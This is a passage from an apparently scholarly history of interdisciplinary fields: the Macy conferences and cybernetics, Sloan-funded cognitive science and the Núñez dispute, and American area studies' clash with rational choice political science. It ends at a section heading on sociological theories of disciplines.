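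Throughout the series, the group argued about whether the brain worked more by continuous (analog) quantities or by the on-off (digital) signals of McCulloch and Pitts. The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard said in 1946 that it was more analog, and he still held that view in 1950. In October 1947 the group heard Wolfgang Köhler, a leader of Gestalt psychology, which holds that people perceive organised wholes before parts. He explained perception by continuous fields in the brain. McCulloch and Pitts dismissed this as theory without evidence, and Köhler did not come back. His colleague Molly Harrower later resigned from the group.

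The mathematicians and engineers also objected to talk of minds. Kubie presented psychoanalytic ideas year after year, but Pitts could find no coherent theory in them, and Bateson, who was not a mathematician, could find no objectivity. Bigelow and Pitts had spent years criticising psychiatrists for using words like "learned", and when Ashby brought his homeostat to the ninth conference in 1952, they challenged him to explain in what sense it learned.

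Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, measured information by how much uncertainty a message removes, regardless of its meaning. At the eighth conference the physicist Donald MacKay argued for a theory that included meaning, and the group could not agree on whether information required meaning. A dispute in 1949 was settled more clearly than most. Von Neumann wrote to say that the brain had too few nerve cells to account for human abilities, and Pitts showed that he had miscalculated.

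The group first called its subject cybernetics that same year. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist who was still learning English, found the official title, "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", too cumbersome and proposed Wiener's word instead. By 1950 Gerard was warning his colleagues about inflated claims and unearned publicity. Wiener and von Neumann stopped attending after that year. At the end McCulloch had to write up what the group agreed on, and the most he could report was that "we have learned to know one another a bit better".

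Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, concludes that the meetings spread cybernetics but did not create it. Rosenblueth had presented the main ideas at a smaller meeting in 1942, and Whitaker thinks the conferences added little to them beyond the name and some information theory. He points out that the mathematicians and psychologists who took part were still mathematicians and psychologists when they left.

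### Into engineering, computing, neuroscience and therapy

Umpleby traces four lines of descent from cybernetics. The work of von Neumann and Alan Turing became computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics. Wiener's became part of electrical engineering, which uses feedback in systems from thermostats to automated assembly lines. McCulloch's interest in how brains produce knowledge led to "second-order cybernetics", which studies the observer as part of the system observed. Bateson and Mead took cybernetic ideas into anthropology, psychology and family therapy.

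This family tree overstates the influence of cybernetics in places. Turing had described his universal computing machine in 1936, before cybernetics existed. Feedback analysis, which cybernetics made famous, was already established in control engineering. Electrical engineers had been doing it for about two decades when the conferences began, as Whitaker notes, and the Macy group seems never to have invited anyone to talk about that work. The influence of cybernetics is easier to show in computing. Von Neumann's 1945 paper on the design of the EDVAC, an early digital computer, cited McCulloch and Pitts and described the machine as though it were made of idealised nerve cells instead of vacuum tubes.

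Researchers interested in brains then separated from those interested in programs. Umpleby dates the split to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, after which cyberneticians and artificial intelligence researchers had little to do with each other. Engineers wanted useful machines, while neurophysiologists wanted to know how thinking worked. Artificial neural networks, which descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons, had supporters into the 1960s and revived in the 1980s. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, call them the most notable of the "splinters of influence" that cybernetics left.

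Family therapists took from cybernetics the idea of feedback, which Bateson applied to families. Each person's behaviour both responds to the others' and provokes their next response. If a husband withdraws because his wife criticises him, and she criticises him because he withdraws, it is pointless to ask who started it, but a therapist can try to interrupt the loop. Bateson's work also led him to the "double bind", in which someone cannot satisfy one demand without failing another. In the late 1970s von Foerster worked with therapists in Palo Alto, California, and second-order cybernetics influenced them considerably, since a therapist is part of what she observes.

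### Why the programmes closed

Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, and it became the leading American centre for cybernetics. Ashby moved there from England after a 1961 conference. In the early 1970s the Mansfield Amendment, a law passed during the campus protests over Vietnam, cut off government money for research without a military purpose, including the laboratory's. Von Foerster retired in 1976. Most other American programmes also closed when their founders retired or died.

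Umpleby, who took his doctorate at Illinois and later led the American Society for Cybernetics, blames the organisation of universities by discipline, and says established disciplines often see fields like cybernetics as a threat. He was a participant, but his explanation fits what happened. Cybernetics had few degree programmes of its own, so it lacked the cycle of training and hiring that sustains a discipline.

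The society could not make up for this. A Washington lunch club whose members came from the CIA, IBM and the Atomic Energy Commission founded it in 1964, and it owed more to the Cold War than to the Macy group. The Soviet Union was funding cybernetics generously in the hope of running its planned economy better, and some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap". A National Science Foundation grant helped the society start a journal, but it then lost control of the journal in a dispute with the publisher. Membership usually stayed below 400, and fell to about a hundred after the members decided in 1987 to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics. Umpleby adds that the field lacked unity partly because cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals.

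### Was anything lost?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks cybernetics dissolved because little held it together. In *Cybernetics* (1996), a page from his online notebooks, he grants that people did a lot of good science under the name, but argues that a completely general science of machines would be the mathematics of dynamics or of computation, which other people already study. A narrower science of communication and control would have to cover nerves, circuits and governments, which work very differently in detail. They share only very general features, such as the need for feedback (though animals can also control their actions without it) and for a channel to carry information, and he thought specialists had already absorbed these. His example is *Spikes*, a book on how nerve cells encode information, which would once have been a masterwork of cybernetics and is now just good neuroscience.

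In August 2021 he added a partial retraction. He called it "overly optimistic" to have assumed that people had taken in ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel wherever those ideas were useful. This concession is larger than it looks, because if organisations still fail for lack of feedback, then the disciplines absorbed the mathematics but the advice did not reach everyone who needed it.

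In Technology and Society's *The Next Macy Conference* (2017), Andrew Pickering, a sociologist who has written a history of British cybernetics, says the descendants of cybernetics are thriving in robotics, complexity theory, architecture, psychiatry and the arts, but have lost touch with one another. He thinks engineers and anthropologists at the Macy meetings saw their work as similar because they shared a view of what the world is like. He would like to rebuild that common ground around systems too complex and changeable for anyone to understand fully, which people can only explore and adapt to. He thinks most science instead assumes that the world is knowable and therefore controllable.

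The record of the conferences fits poorly with Pickering's idea of a shared cybernetic worldview, since people who shared one would hardly have spent seven years arguing over whether the brain was digital and whether psychiatry was a science. Pickering admits that several versions of the worldview circulated, and Umpleby wonders whether the movement ever cohered. But the conferences regularly brought together people who disagreed this sharply, and the disciplines that took over the methods had no reason to keep doing so. Umpleby sees one bad result at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, where researchers studying complex systems rarely cite cybernetics and, in his view, have had to reinvent some of it.

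The historian Geoffrey Bowker was less sympathetic to the field's ambitions. In a 1993 article quoted in *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022), he called cybernetics a "universal discipline" with an "imperialist rhetoric". He argued that its advocates backed their claim to universality by reinterpreting human history, offering every science a common language and reassigning the work among them. If he is right, this attempt to reorganise the established disciplines is enough to explain their hostility.

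Pangaro and Temizel reply that Bowker oversimplifies a varied field, and that the ethics of second-order cybernetics discourage any imperial stance. But von Foerster introduced that term only in 1974, so those ethics are a poor defence of the claims cyberneticians made in the 1940s and 1950s. Gerard's complaint about inflated claims at the 1950 meeting supports Bowker. Pangaro, as president of the American Society for Cybernetics, has tried to revive the older spirit with a series of "#NewMacy" meetings. The first, in September 2020, was about why cybernetics could not tame pandemics.

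### The Sloan Foundation and cognitive science

Cognitive science, the study of the mind by several disciplines, inherited some of the same questions, but its patron had more specific aims for it. George Miller, a psychologist who helped found the field, dates its conception to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, Noam Chomsky presented a mathematical theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller (2003) recalls in *The cognitive revolution* that he left feeling that all of this belonged to a larger whole.

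Research went on for twenty years under various names. In 1976 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which had just finished a successful neuroscience programme, decided that the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind, and chose the label "cognitive science". One of its staff was considering whether to recommend investing in artificial intelligence. Miller lobbied "shamelessly" against this, arguing that the money would go on computers and that artificial intelligence was only part of a larger movement. The foundation was already sensitive to the charge that it had become an annexe of MIT's endowment, so it welcomed his case for spreading the money more widely.

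Miller named six disciplines. He considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy peripheral. A committee from several of them met once, in Kansas City, to prepare a report on the state of the field in 1978. Its members soon became unwilling to judge one another's subjects, so each summarised his own and the editors patched the pieces together. The report's one diagram showed the disciplines in a hexagon, with lines joining the eleven of fifteen possible pairs that already had a joint area of research. Cybernetics, which its proponents had once hoped would unite the sciences, appeared as the line between computer science and neuroscience.

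The foundation then gave grants to several universities on condition that they spend the money on communication between disciplines. Seminars and symposia flourished for several years. Miller regretted that Sloan did not follow up the programme, though he thought it had made many scholars familiar with work outside their own subjects. Researchers had also built institutions of their own, launching the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, before the Sloan report, and incorporating the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* counts more than sixty universities in North America and Europe that went on to establish programmes, while cybernetics had nothing comparable.

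### What Núñez and colleagues measured

Rafael Núñez and colleagues (2019) asked in *What happened to cognitive science?* whether the six disciplines had merged into one field. According to Bender's summary in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (2019), the study used four indicators. Two came from the society's journal: the authors' departments for its 1,020 articles since 2000, and the pattern of citations between it and other journals in 2000, 2007 and 2014. The other two were the disciplines in which universities' cognitive science faculty had taken their doctorates and the courses that programmes required.

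Psychology dominated the journal's authorship and citations, and many of the faculty had trained in it. Fewer than a tenth of the authors' affiliations were with cognitive science departments or programmes. Anthropology had practically vanished, and the doctoral programmes had no faculty trained in it and required no courses in it. Programmes taught such different material that Núñez and colleagues found no common curriculum. They concluded that cognitive science had failed to become a coherent interdisciplinary field, judging it by the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard that a successful research programme has a "hard core" of shared assumptions that keeps yielding new results.

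### The defence of pluralism

Eleven commentaries appeared in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's other journal. In *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, Gentner (2019) denied that anyone had promised a single theory. She wrote to two of the society's three founders. Donald Norman replied that he had "most definitely" never expected one coherent view of cognition, and that no discipline has one. Allan Collins said he had not thought about it, and had wanted a journal where artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics could meet. In *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, Cooper (2019) also argued that many early researchers had never intended a unified field.

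Both men were answering forty years later, after reading the article that called their field a failure. Miller remembered things differently. In 2003, well before the dispute, he wrote that he still found "the original dream of a unified science" irresistible. So the founders seem to have wanted different things, and the one who hoped for a unified science was Miller, who had talked the patron into a broad programme. In answer to the commentaries, Núñez and colleagues insisted that several disciplines working side by side are different from a single field that combines them. Gentner replies that combining them would be a mistake. When models of the mind based on neural networks arrived in the 1980s, they contradicted the field's assumption that thought consists of operations on symbols. The journal published them anyway, after a bitter fight, and Gentner thinks a field with a fixed theory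 would have missed them.

Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticized the citation analysis by Núñez and colleagues. They had used hierarchical clustering, which groups the journals with the most similar citations, then combines those groups until they form one tree. A journal that draws equally on psychology and linguistics must still be placed on one branch, so the technique is badly suited to finding a field that connects several others. Schunn also noticed that the core cognitive science journals had formed a tighter cluster by 2014, further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology, which counts against the study's conclusion. He doubted that Lakatos's standard was fair, since nobody says cognitive psychology has failed even though its researchers still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, which they have studied since the 1880s.

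Bender looked for anthropology in *Topics in Cognitive Science* and found it in about 12% of the contributions to the journal's themed collections from 2009 to 2018. The journal's editors deliberately seek out neglected subjects, so the figure is better evidence of their goodwill than of the field's balance. She also points to an article in *Cognitive Science* that she considers a model of interdisciplinary work involving anthropology. More than half of its 51 sources were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, so a count of journal citations would have missed nearly all the anthropology in it. She adds that once a field has fully absorbed an idea, its members forget where the idea came from, so a successfully integrated discipline can appear to be absent.

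Hardly anyone disputed psychology's dominance. In 2010 Gentner predicted, in mock gloom, that psychology would take over the field completely by 2038. She estimated from two issues per decade that psychologists' share of the journal's papers rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. She also reported Cooper's larger analysis of papers submitted to the journal. The shares in that analysis add up to more than 100%, so authors could evidently list more than one field.

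| Field listed by authors | 2002–06 | 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

Psychology may have peaked, but the decline of computer science within the field is a problem for the pluralists. Gentner compares cognitive science to a group of people with six languages who learn enough of one another's to solve a common problem. That works only if researchers from all six disciplines keep taking part. Two of the journal's four founders came from artificial intelligence, but Gentner observes that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that do not require them to think about how minds work.

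### What remained of the two fields

Cybernetics' methods spread so widely that it is often hard to tell which ones the disciplines already had. Most of its people kept their posts in mathematics, psychology and engineering throughout. The name survives in the prefix "cyber-" and in a few societies, including the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. Fremont-Smith's mission did worst. Mead told the American Society for Cybernetics at its first conference that she and her colleagues had expected to go on to real interdisciplinary research in a shared language, but that "the whole thing fragmented" instead.

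Cognitive science changed psychology more than it changed the other five disciplines. Gentner credits it with making theories of internal mental structures and detailed computer models acceptable in psychology, and most of the authors in its journal were psychologists. Departments, a society and a journal still use the name, but the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini stopped using it years ago and, in *From cognitive science to the mind sciences*, urges others to do the same. Schunn would accept the plural, "cognitive sciences", which Miller already preferred.

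Cognitive neuroscience, a narrower specialty that studies how the brain produces thought, most clearly continued Sloan's original aim of connecting brain and mind. Miller credits one of the foundation's smaller grants, to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, with starting the field. Other patrons then funded it. In 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*, the McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts were spending $12 million on research into mind and brain, including a new centre for cognitive neuroscience in La Jolla.

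## Area studies and the dispute with the disciplines, 1943–2025

Area studies is the study of one part of the world, such as Southeast Asia or Latin America, by researchers from several disciplines who learn its languages and history. Its American patrons had a more practical purpose than the Macy or Sloan foundations. They wanted people who understood the places where the United States suddenly had troops, rivals and allies, and the country had very few such people. By 1940, American universities had awarded no more than 60 doctorates on the non-Western world, most of them on antiquity, according to Szanton (2002) in *The Politics of Knowledge*.

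### Wartime analysts and foundation money

*Contextualizing the Contextualizers* (Busse, Valbjørn and colleagues, 2024) traces the beginnings of area studies to Carnegie and Rockefeller grants in the 1920s and 1930s, but the field grew quickly only after the Second World War. The Office of Strategic Services, the wartime American intelligence agency, recruited many of the country's few regional specialists as analysts. Most returned to universities after the war, and veterans of the agency set up research centres on many campuses. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an independent body that organises research with foundations' money, backed them and in 1947 published Robert Hall's plea for universities to make area studies a permanent part of their work.

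The Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie philanthropies then held a series of meetings that ended in broad agreement that the country had to learn to act effectively in unfamiliar societies. They had in mind the Soviet Union, China, and the colonies in Africa and Asia that were becoming independent. Ford paid for most of what followed. Its fellowship programme, which made its first awards in 1951, gave doctoral students two years of language and interdisciplinary training and two more for research abroad and writing up. By 1972 it had supported about 2,050 students. Ford also gave $120 million to some 15 universities for area studies centres. Szanton puts Ford's total spending on the field between 1951 and 1966 at more than $270 million.

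In 1972 Ford handed the fellowships to regional committees run jointly by the SSRC and the American Council of Learned Societies. Over the next thirty years the two councils awarded nearly 3,000 more dissertation fellowships and 2,800 grants to researchers with doctorates. The committees brought together specialists from many universities, and their grants gave a young scholar of Thailand or Peru a national reputation independent of her own department's opinion.

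The federal government became the other large patron. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, whose Title VI paid for regional centres and language teaching. By about 2002 the programme was helping some 125 centres with their administration, language courses and public events. *International Studies, Area Studies, and American Greatness* (Pepinsky 2017) also lists fellowships for students of foreign languages among the programmes Title VI supported.

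The researchers soon departed from the patrons' aims. Reuben Frodin, a Ford official, would exclaim "not another study of Pushkin?!" at the proposals he received, though he fought to keep the funding going. By the 1960s many Southeast Asia specialists were publicly attacking the war in Vietnam, and many Latin Americanists opposed American policy towards Cuba. Szanton, whose book defends the field, concludes that for at least forty years it had been grossly inaccurate to call area studies a servant of the Cold War. That is a fair reply to critics on the left, but it also means that patrons who wanted help with foreign policy had funded something else.

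### Centres taught, departments hired

Universities first tried setting up separate departments for area studies. A department of South Asian studies, for instance, could teach the region's languages, literature and history, grant degrees and hire its own staff. In the 1940s and 1950s the field's founders thought such departments essential. But academics in other departments looked down on them as political creations without a real discipline. By the 1970s the great majority of new regional specialists were taking doctorates in history, anthropology or political science and then finding jobs in those departments, and the area departments shrank.

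Centres did much better, largely because they threatened nobody. A centre typically organised lectures, paid for language courses and research trips, built up the library and brought together a historian, an economist and a musicologist who worked on the same country. It had no posts to fill and usually granted no degrees. A contributor to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2016) describes area studies centres as "amalgams arranged by courtesy appointments", whose members belong to disciplines that control hiring. A Latin Americanist could spend most of her week at the Latin American centre, but the sociology department decided whether to employ her.

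In the SSRC's *Early Cold War Research and the Enduring Relevance Question*, the political scientist Michael Desch argues that the patrons caused this themselves by placing regional experts throughout the ordinary departments, which increased the number of experts but left them to be judged by each discipline's standards. In political science those standards were already changing. Some of the criticism of area studies came from the SSRC itself, which also ran the area committees. In a 1948 report for the council, the sociologist Talcott Parsons dismissed area studies as mostly fact-finding. In 1952 an SSRC seminar on comparative politics, the branch of political science that compares countries, agreed that the regional approach had made the subject parochial, descriptive and short of theory.

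For a long time, the patrons' money protected area specialists. Robert Bates, a Harvard political scientist who made his name with years of fieldwork in Africa, explains in *Area Studies and the Discipline* (1997) that specialists in political science had their own seminars, fellowships and travel funds through the centres, so they had little reason to defer to the head of their department. When the money began to shrink at the end of the Cold War, power moved back to the department heads, who could now apply their own criteria.

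Those criteria increasingly came from rational choice theory, which explains politics by assuming that people have settled goals and choose whatever they expect will best serve those goals. Cohn's *Irrational Exuberance* (1999) describes how William Riker made the University of Rochester the approach's first stronghold. Riker persuaded the university to let graduate students in political science count statistics towards its requirement to learn a second modern language. By the late 1990s, about 40% of the articles in the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's leading journal, used rational choice, according to one count Cohn reports.

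### An Indonesia specialist comes up for tenure

A hypothetical political scientist who studies Indonesia joins a large American university in 1989. A federal fellowship paid for her language training, and she spent eighteen months in a town in East Java finding out how village heads delivered votes to President Suharto's ruling party. The university's Southeast Asia centre pays for her return visits. Its director, an anthropologist, considers her the best young scholar on campus. In six years she publishes a book and four articles, three of them in journals that only specialists on the region read.

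In 1995 she comes up for tenure, which will either give her a permanent post or end her employment. The director writes a glowing letter, but only the political science department votes, and half its members study American elections or Congress. None of them reads Indonesian, so they can't tell a shrewd interview from a gullible one. They can count her articles in the journals they read themselves and see whether she uses statistics. One of them asks what Indonesia has taught the discipline. She could point to her finding that voters obeyed a village head only when he controlled their access to land, which might well be true in Mexico or Sicily too, but she had presented it as a discovery about Java. The department turns her down and advertises for someone with training in formal theory.

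The Indonesia specialist could have spent those six years learning game theory, but then she would have had less time for the fieldwork that made her book good. Bates thought that most young academics could not master both a region and the new techniques before the tenure decision. He also observed that departments too often refused promotion to people they would once have promoted readily, because they hoped to hire someone from the next generation instead. He proposed that departments credit investment in new skills as well as results. Under this proposal, if she had taken courses in statistics, her department would have counted them in her favour even if she had not yet published anything using statistics.

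Departments could also use their power over appointments against the theorists, and research centres such as Harvard's Center for International Affairs had no vote. Around 1997 Harvard's government department rejected two rational choice scholars of international relations its search committee had recommended. Cohn reports that moderates who had been sympathetic to the approach voted against them, partly because they feared that no traditional scholars would be left in the subject.

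### The dispute of the 1990s

By early 1996 the SSRC and the American Council of Learned Societies had decided to abolish their joint area committees. A 1999 account that Busse and colleagues quote attributes the decision to a need for less study of "regional particularisms" and more of globally relevant themes. Some large foundations also withdrew their support. The Cold War was over, and many people in the foundations expected markets and democracy to make countries more alike.

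Bates, then president of the American Political Science Association's section on comparative politics, responded in its newsletter with a 1996 letter, *Area Studies and the Discipline*. He wrote that academics had reached a consensus that "area studies has failed to generate scientific knowledge". He said regional specialists had sided with the humanities, knew less statistics and mathematics than their colleagues, opposed appointing people without language skills, and objected to new methods they had not learned well enough to understand.

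The rest of the letter is much friendlier than its opening. Bates did not welcome the decline of area studies, and called the reluctance to pay for the field a loss to the social sciences. One of his predecessors had suggested that regional specialists should serve political scientists as language experts serve linguists, and another expected them to move to history departments and record data for others to analyse. Bates rejected both ideas and proposed "mutual infusion" instead. Many readers did not believe him and, according to Cohn, took the phrase to mean that specialists would collect the facts and rational choice theorists would do the thinking.

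Specialists on Asia had already started their own attack. In the summer of 1994 Chalmers Johnson, an authority on Japan, and E. B. Keehn called rational choice in Asian studies "a disaster in the making" in the title of an article in *The National Interest*. Walt (1999) cited the article when he made similar complaints about rational choice in the study of international security. The article did not sway the comparative politics section, which in 1997 gave its best-book prize to J. Mark Ramseyer and Frances Rosenbluth. They had used the economic theory of cartels to explain why Japan's ruling oligarchs opened politics to competition and why democracy collapsed there in the 1930s. In announcing the prize, the section predicted that the book would be controversial among Japan scholars.

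John Harbeson, a political scientist who worked on Africa, answered Bates in the journal of the African Studies Association. Harbeson (1997), in *Area Studies and the Disciplines*, noted that Bates had used the end of the committees to announce a consensus against area studies, even as he deplored the declining investment in it. In an angrier and more specific letter to the newsletter, Harbeson argued that a valid theory of comparative politics has to hold in several regions, yet theories of how countries become democratic still rested mostly on Europe and the United States. Bates had accused specialists of resisting theory, but in Harbeson's experience scholars of the West refused to believe that research on Africa could contribute any.

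The newsletter printed that letter in the same issue as Bates's *Farewell* (1997), his last message as president. In it, he regretted most of all that *The Chronicle of Higher Education* had become involved. In a reply to Bates in that issue, his Harvard colleague Peter Hall complained that people were using "area studies" in three senses. It could mean describing one country with no interest in any other, using deep knowledge of one country to develop propositions about many, or the centres where specialists met. Bates's charges applied mainly to the first, but the SSRC's decision and the shrinking budgets affected all three.

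### The peaceful villages of the Plateau Tonga

Bates's 1997 essay has the best short example of what he wanted. The anthropologist Elizabeth Colson had lived among the Plateau Tonga of Zambia, who shared their belongings and settled their affairs calmly in village assemblies. She found that beneath this calm they feared one another's envy and anger. Colson concluded that the fear kept the peace, because people behaved considerately to avoid provoking violence. Bates restated her argument in terms of game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. Considerate behavior was an equilibrium because each person expected to suffer for abandoning it.

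Bates gives no numbers, but a simple version shows what he thought a model could add. Suppose a farmer can let his cattle eat a neighbour's maize and gain g this season. The neighbour will then start a feud that costs him c in every later season. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much next season matters to him compared with this one. The future costs are worth dc + d²c + d³c and so on, so he leaves the maize alone as long as:

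g ≤ dc / (1 − d)

With g at 5, c at 2 and d at 0.8, he would lose 8 from the feud, so he leaves the maize alone. If d falls to 0.6, perhaps because he plans to move to the city, he would lose only 3, so he takes it. Colson's account was convincing without the algebra, but the algebra has implications she had not set out to test. For example, people about to leave should be worse neighbours, and a family with no one to pursue a feud should lose more maize. If a researcher went to the villages and found the opposite, that would be evidence against the explanation. Bates valued formal models mainly because they could be tested in this way. He thought even an obvious prediction was worth having, because testing it could show that the whole theory was wrong.

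He was equally clear that the theorist needs the anthropologist. Suppose a visitor sees a family head refuse to help a young relative pay for his marriage. The refusal might be the first unfriendly act between them, or it might be punishment for an insult three years earlier, and the two will make up afterwards. The game theorist would analyse the two cases quite differently, but would need someone who knows the family to say which one the visitor is watching, because the theory can't settle it.

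Ashutosh Varshney, who had written his first book in the rational choice tradition and then turned to ethnic conflict in India, thought the approach lacked more than facts. In the newsletter he agreed that it worked well for economic policy and for legislatures with firm rules, but argued that it could not easily explain why people join a nationalist movement early, when they risk prison or death and any reward is distant. Self-interest can explain joining once the movement is about to take power, or once the state has collapsed and people fear their neighbours, but most ethnic conflicts never reach either point. Varshney borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's term "value-rational" for people who reason from a conviction and act on it more or less regardless of the cost.

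A modeller can always reply by adding the satisfaction of serving the cause to the benefits. Political scientists had already tried this with voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so a person who weighs only the effort of voting against its practical benefits should stay at home. Riker and a colleague repaired the theory by adding the "psychic gratification" of voting. In 1994 two Yale political scientists, Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, pointed out that this merely amounts to saying that people vote when it makes them feel good or when they think they should. It doesn't explain why they feel that way, which is the interesting question. The Tonga model is open to the same objection. It shows that fear of a feud can keep the peace, but it assumes the fear, and only someone like Colson could find out where the fear came from.

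So the two sides disagreed more about who should get the next job than about the Tonga. Bates wanted political scientists who could do both kinds of work, and he had just obtained a first grant for an African studies centre at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *AREA STUDIES vs. RATIONAL CHOICE*. But he told the newspaper that foundations should pay for a region only if it could teach something more powerful than other regions could, a test that no specialist who thought Indonesia was worth understanding for its own sake could have accepted.

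### Who won?

Graduate students in the early 2000s learned from their teachers that the disciplines had defeated area studies. Thomas Pepinsky, a Cornell political scientist who works on Southeast Asia, came to doubt this in the first days of the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In *Area Studies and Comparative Politics*, Pepinsky (2022) observed that many of his colleagues were using detailed knowledge of the region to explain the war to the public, that tenure committees now valued such writing, and that hardly anyone still talked about rational choice. If area studies had won, he wrote, the result "would look awfully similar" to the present. He ran Cornell's federally funded Southeast Asia centre at the time, so he had reason to hope that area studies had won.

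In 2025 he published more evidence with Jordan Gans-Morse and Daniel Gingerich. They analysed roughly 4,500 articles from leading journals between 1980 and 2020 and surveyed members of the American Political Science Association in 2022–23. *Comparative Politics and the New Area Studies* (2025) reports that researchers had moved from theory towards evidence, and from data on many countries at once towards studies of one country or region. They had also moved from whole political systems to individuals and small groups, and from description to causal inference (establishing what caused what). Pepinsky (2018) had already described the return of the single-country study, using a dataset he built with Katharina Obermeier.

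Causal inference helped bring back the study of single countries. The best evidence that one thing causes another comes from an experiment, or from an accident that resembles one, and such accidents usually happen in one place. Suppose the Indonesia specialist's department hires a second one in 2020. The new colleague learns that a ministry once chose by lottery which villages would have their accounts inspected. Because the choice was random, he can compare inspected villages with the rest and attribute any difference in corruption to the inspections. He has to read the ministry's records in Indonesian, and he has to know the country well enough to suspect that some village heads paid to stay off the list. He would get the wrong answer if he followed the advice of the methodologist Gary King, who in 1996 urged political scientists to try to show that "context makes no difference whatsoever".

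In *Comparative Politics Needs Area Studies, and Area Studies Needs Comparative Politics*, a companion article from October 2025, Pepinsky calls the rational choice revolution "mostly unsuccessful". This is probably right about the most ambitious theorists, who wanted one framework for all of social science. But area studies did not win as a result. By Pepinsky's account, statistical research has displaced qualitative research such as interviews and archival work, and critics, who have included Pepinsky himself, find some of the new single-country studies technically impressive but empty. Teele (2019) argues that young scholars now regard small questions as the only safe ones, and that many of them import hypotheses from American politics without asking whether they fit. In Hall's terms, the second kind of area studies has done well because departments can use it. There is much less evidence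 that the first kind has revived, since an article about a single country may have been written by someone who never learned its language.

The dispute may also have divided the field less than its participants remember. Munck and Snyder examined articles from 1989 to 2004 in the three main American journals of comparative politics and found little support for a stark division between area studies and an economic approach. They left out the regional journals and the general political science journals, where the most committed people on each side would have published. Still, their results suggest that most comparativists carried on with their work during the 1990s without joining either side.

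### Other disciplines and other countries

Political scientists objected to area studies more than other scholars did. Economists had been important in the early programmes, when they hoped to help poor countries develop, but most stopped paying attention to the field as they turned to formal models. Anthropologists and historians had fewer objections, since they were used to studying people in their own setting. Some scholars of culture had a different complaint, that the specialists looked at Asia and the Middle East through the eyes of the colonial officials who had studied these regions before them.

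The dispute also looks largely American. In the 2024 forum that Busse and colleagues edited, Karen Smith describes it as almost absent from Africa. Few African universities have institutes for studying other parts of the world, and most South African scholars of international relations study South Africa or its neighbours. Critics there complained that this research had too much description and too little theory. Smith replies that Americans who study American foreign policy do the same thing, except that their colleagues treat the results as true everywhere. In German sociology, according to Sérgio Costa, regional specialists at first had the humble task of applying sociologists' theories, but since about 2000 they have become equal partners.

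Asel Doolotkeldieva and Stefanie Ortmann give a less encouraging account of Central Asia. Western money, including grants from George Soros's foundation and the American government, helped set up a university in Kyrgyzstan that trained students from across the region in political science. The students learned Western theories in which "clans" explained why Central Asian countries had not become democratic. Other researchers have since discredited much of this, but the idea is still influential in the region, partly because writing about clans is safer than writing about a president's repression of his opponents. Regional specialists had themselves promoted the clan theory, so they too saw the region in Western terms, despite knowing it well.

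These essays are by participants, and nobody has measured the dispute in a comparable way across countries. But they are consistent with the explanation that American institutions did much to cause it. Knowledge of particular places and general theory exist everywhere, but the United States also had well-funded centres staffed by people employed in other departments, and in the 1990s those centres suddenly ran short of money.

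### What the disciplines kept

The disciplines borrowed a good deal from area studies, both methods and ideas. Long fieldwork in the local language was already normal in anthropology, and it became a respectable way to study politics too. Several ideas that specialists developed while studying one region are now widely used. Benedict Anderson, who worked on Indonesia, described nations as "imagined communities", and James Scott based his account of everyday peasant resistance on a village in Malaysia. Students across the social sciences learn both ideas, often without learning that Anderson and Scott were Southeast Asianists.

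Area studies still has many scholars, and hundreds of centres still use its name. Szanton estimates that thousands of college teachers now regularly cover regions that almost nobody taught before 1940, and nearly all of them have what he calls double identities, as a sociologist and a Latin Americanist, for example. Area studies survived much better than cybernetics because its patrons kept paying for half a century and its centres never tried to replace the departments. That funding also left the centres dependent on their patrons, and by October 2025, Pepinsky writes, the Trump administration had set out to dismantle the country's expertise in area studies.

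Whether area studies fulfilled its mission is harder to judge, because its patrons wanted useful advice as well as knowledge. They certainly got the knowledge. Desch thinks political science became less useful to policymakers as it pushed area studies aside. He cites a survey of almost a thousand articles in the discipline's leading journals between 1959 and 1969, which found only one about Vietnam. The survey did not cover regional journals or books, where Vietnam specialists were more likely to publish, so it is better evidence about the discipline than about the specialists. In 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, again asked universities for help, and Desch thinks the work Gates wanted sounded much like old-fashioned area studies.

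Gans-Morse, Gingerich and Pepinsky now want political science departments to reward work for area studies as highly as work for political science, and to treat scholars in the countries they study as full partners. Twenty-eight years earlier, Bates had also asked departments to change how they judged young specialists. Both proposals depend on the departments' goodwill, because departments still make the appointments.

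## Sociological theories of why specialties become disciplines or are absorbed

Area studies had far more money than cybernetics and trained thousands of scholars, yet neither field gained much control over university posts. Operations research gained its own departments, then lost some of them to mergers. Since the 1960s, sociologists have offered several explanations for such differences. They disagree about whether a new field mainly needs jobs, students, the approval of colleagues or a good political campaign, and their answers depend heavily on the cases they studied.

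### A physiologist takes a chair in philosophy

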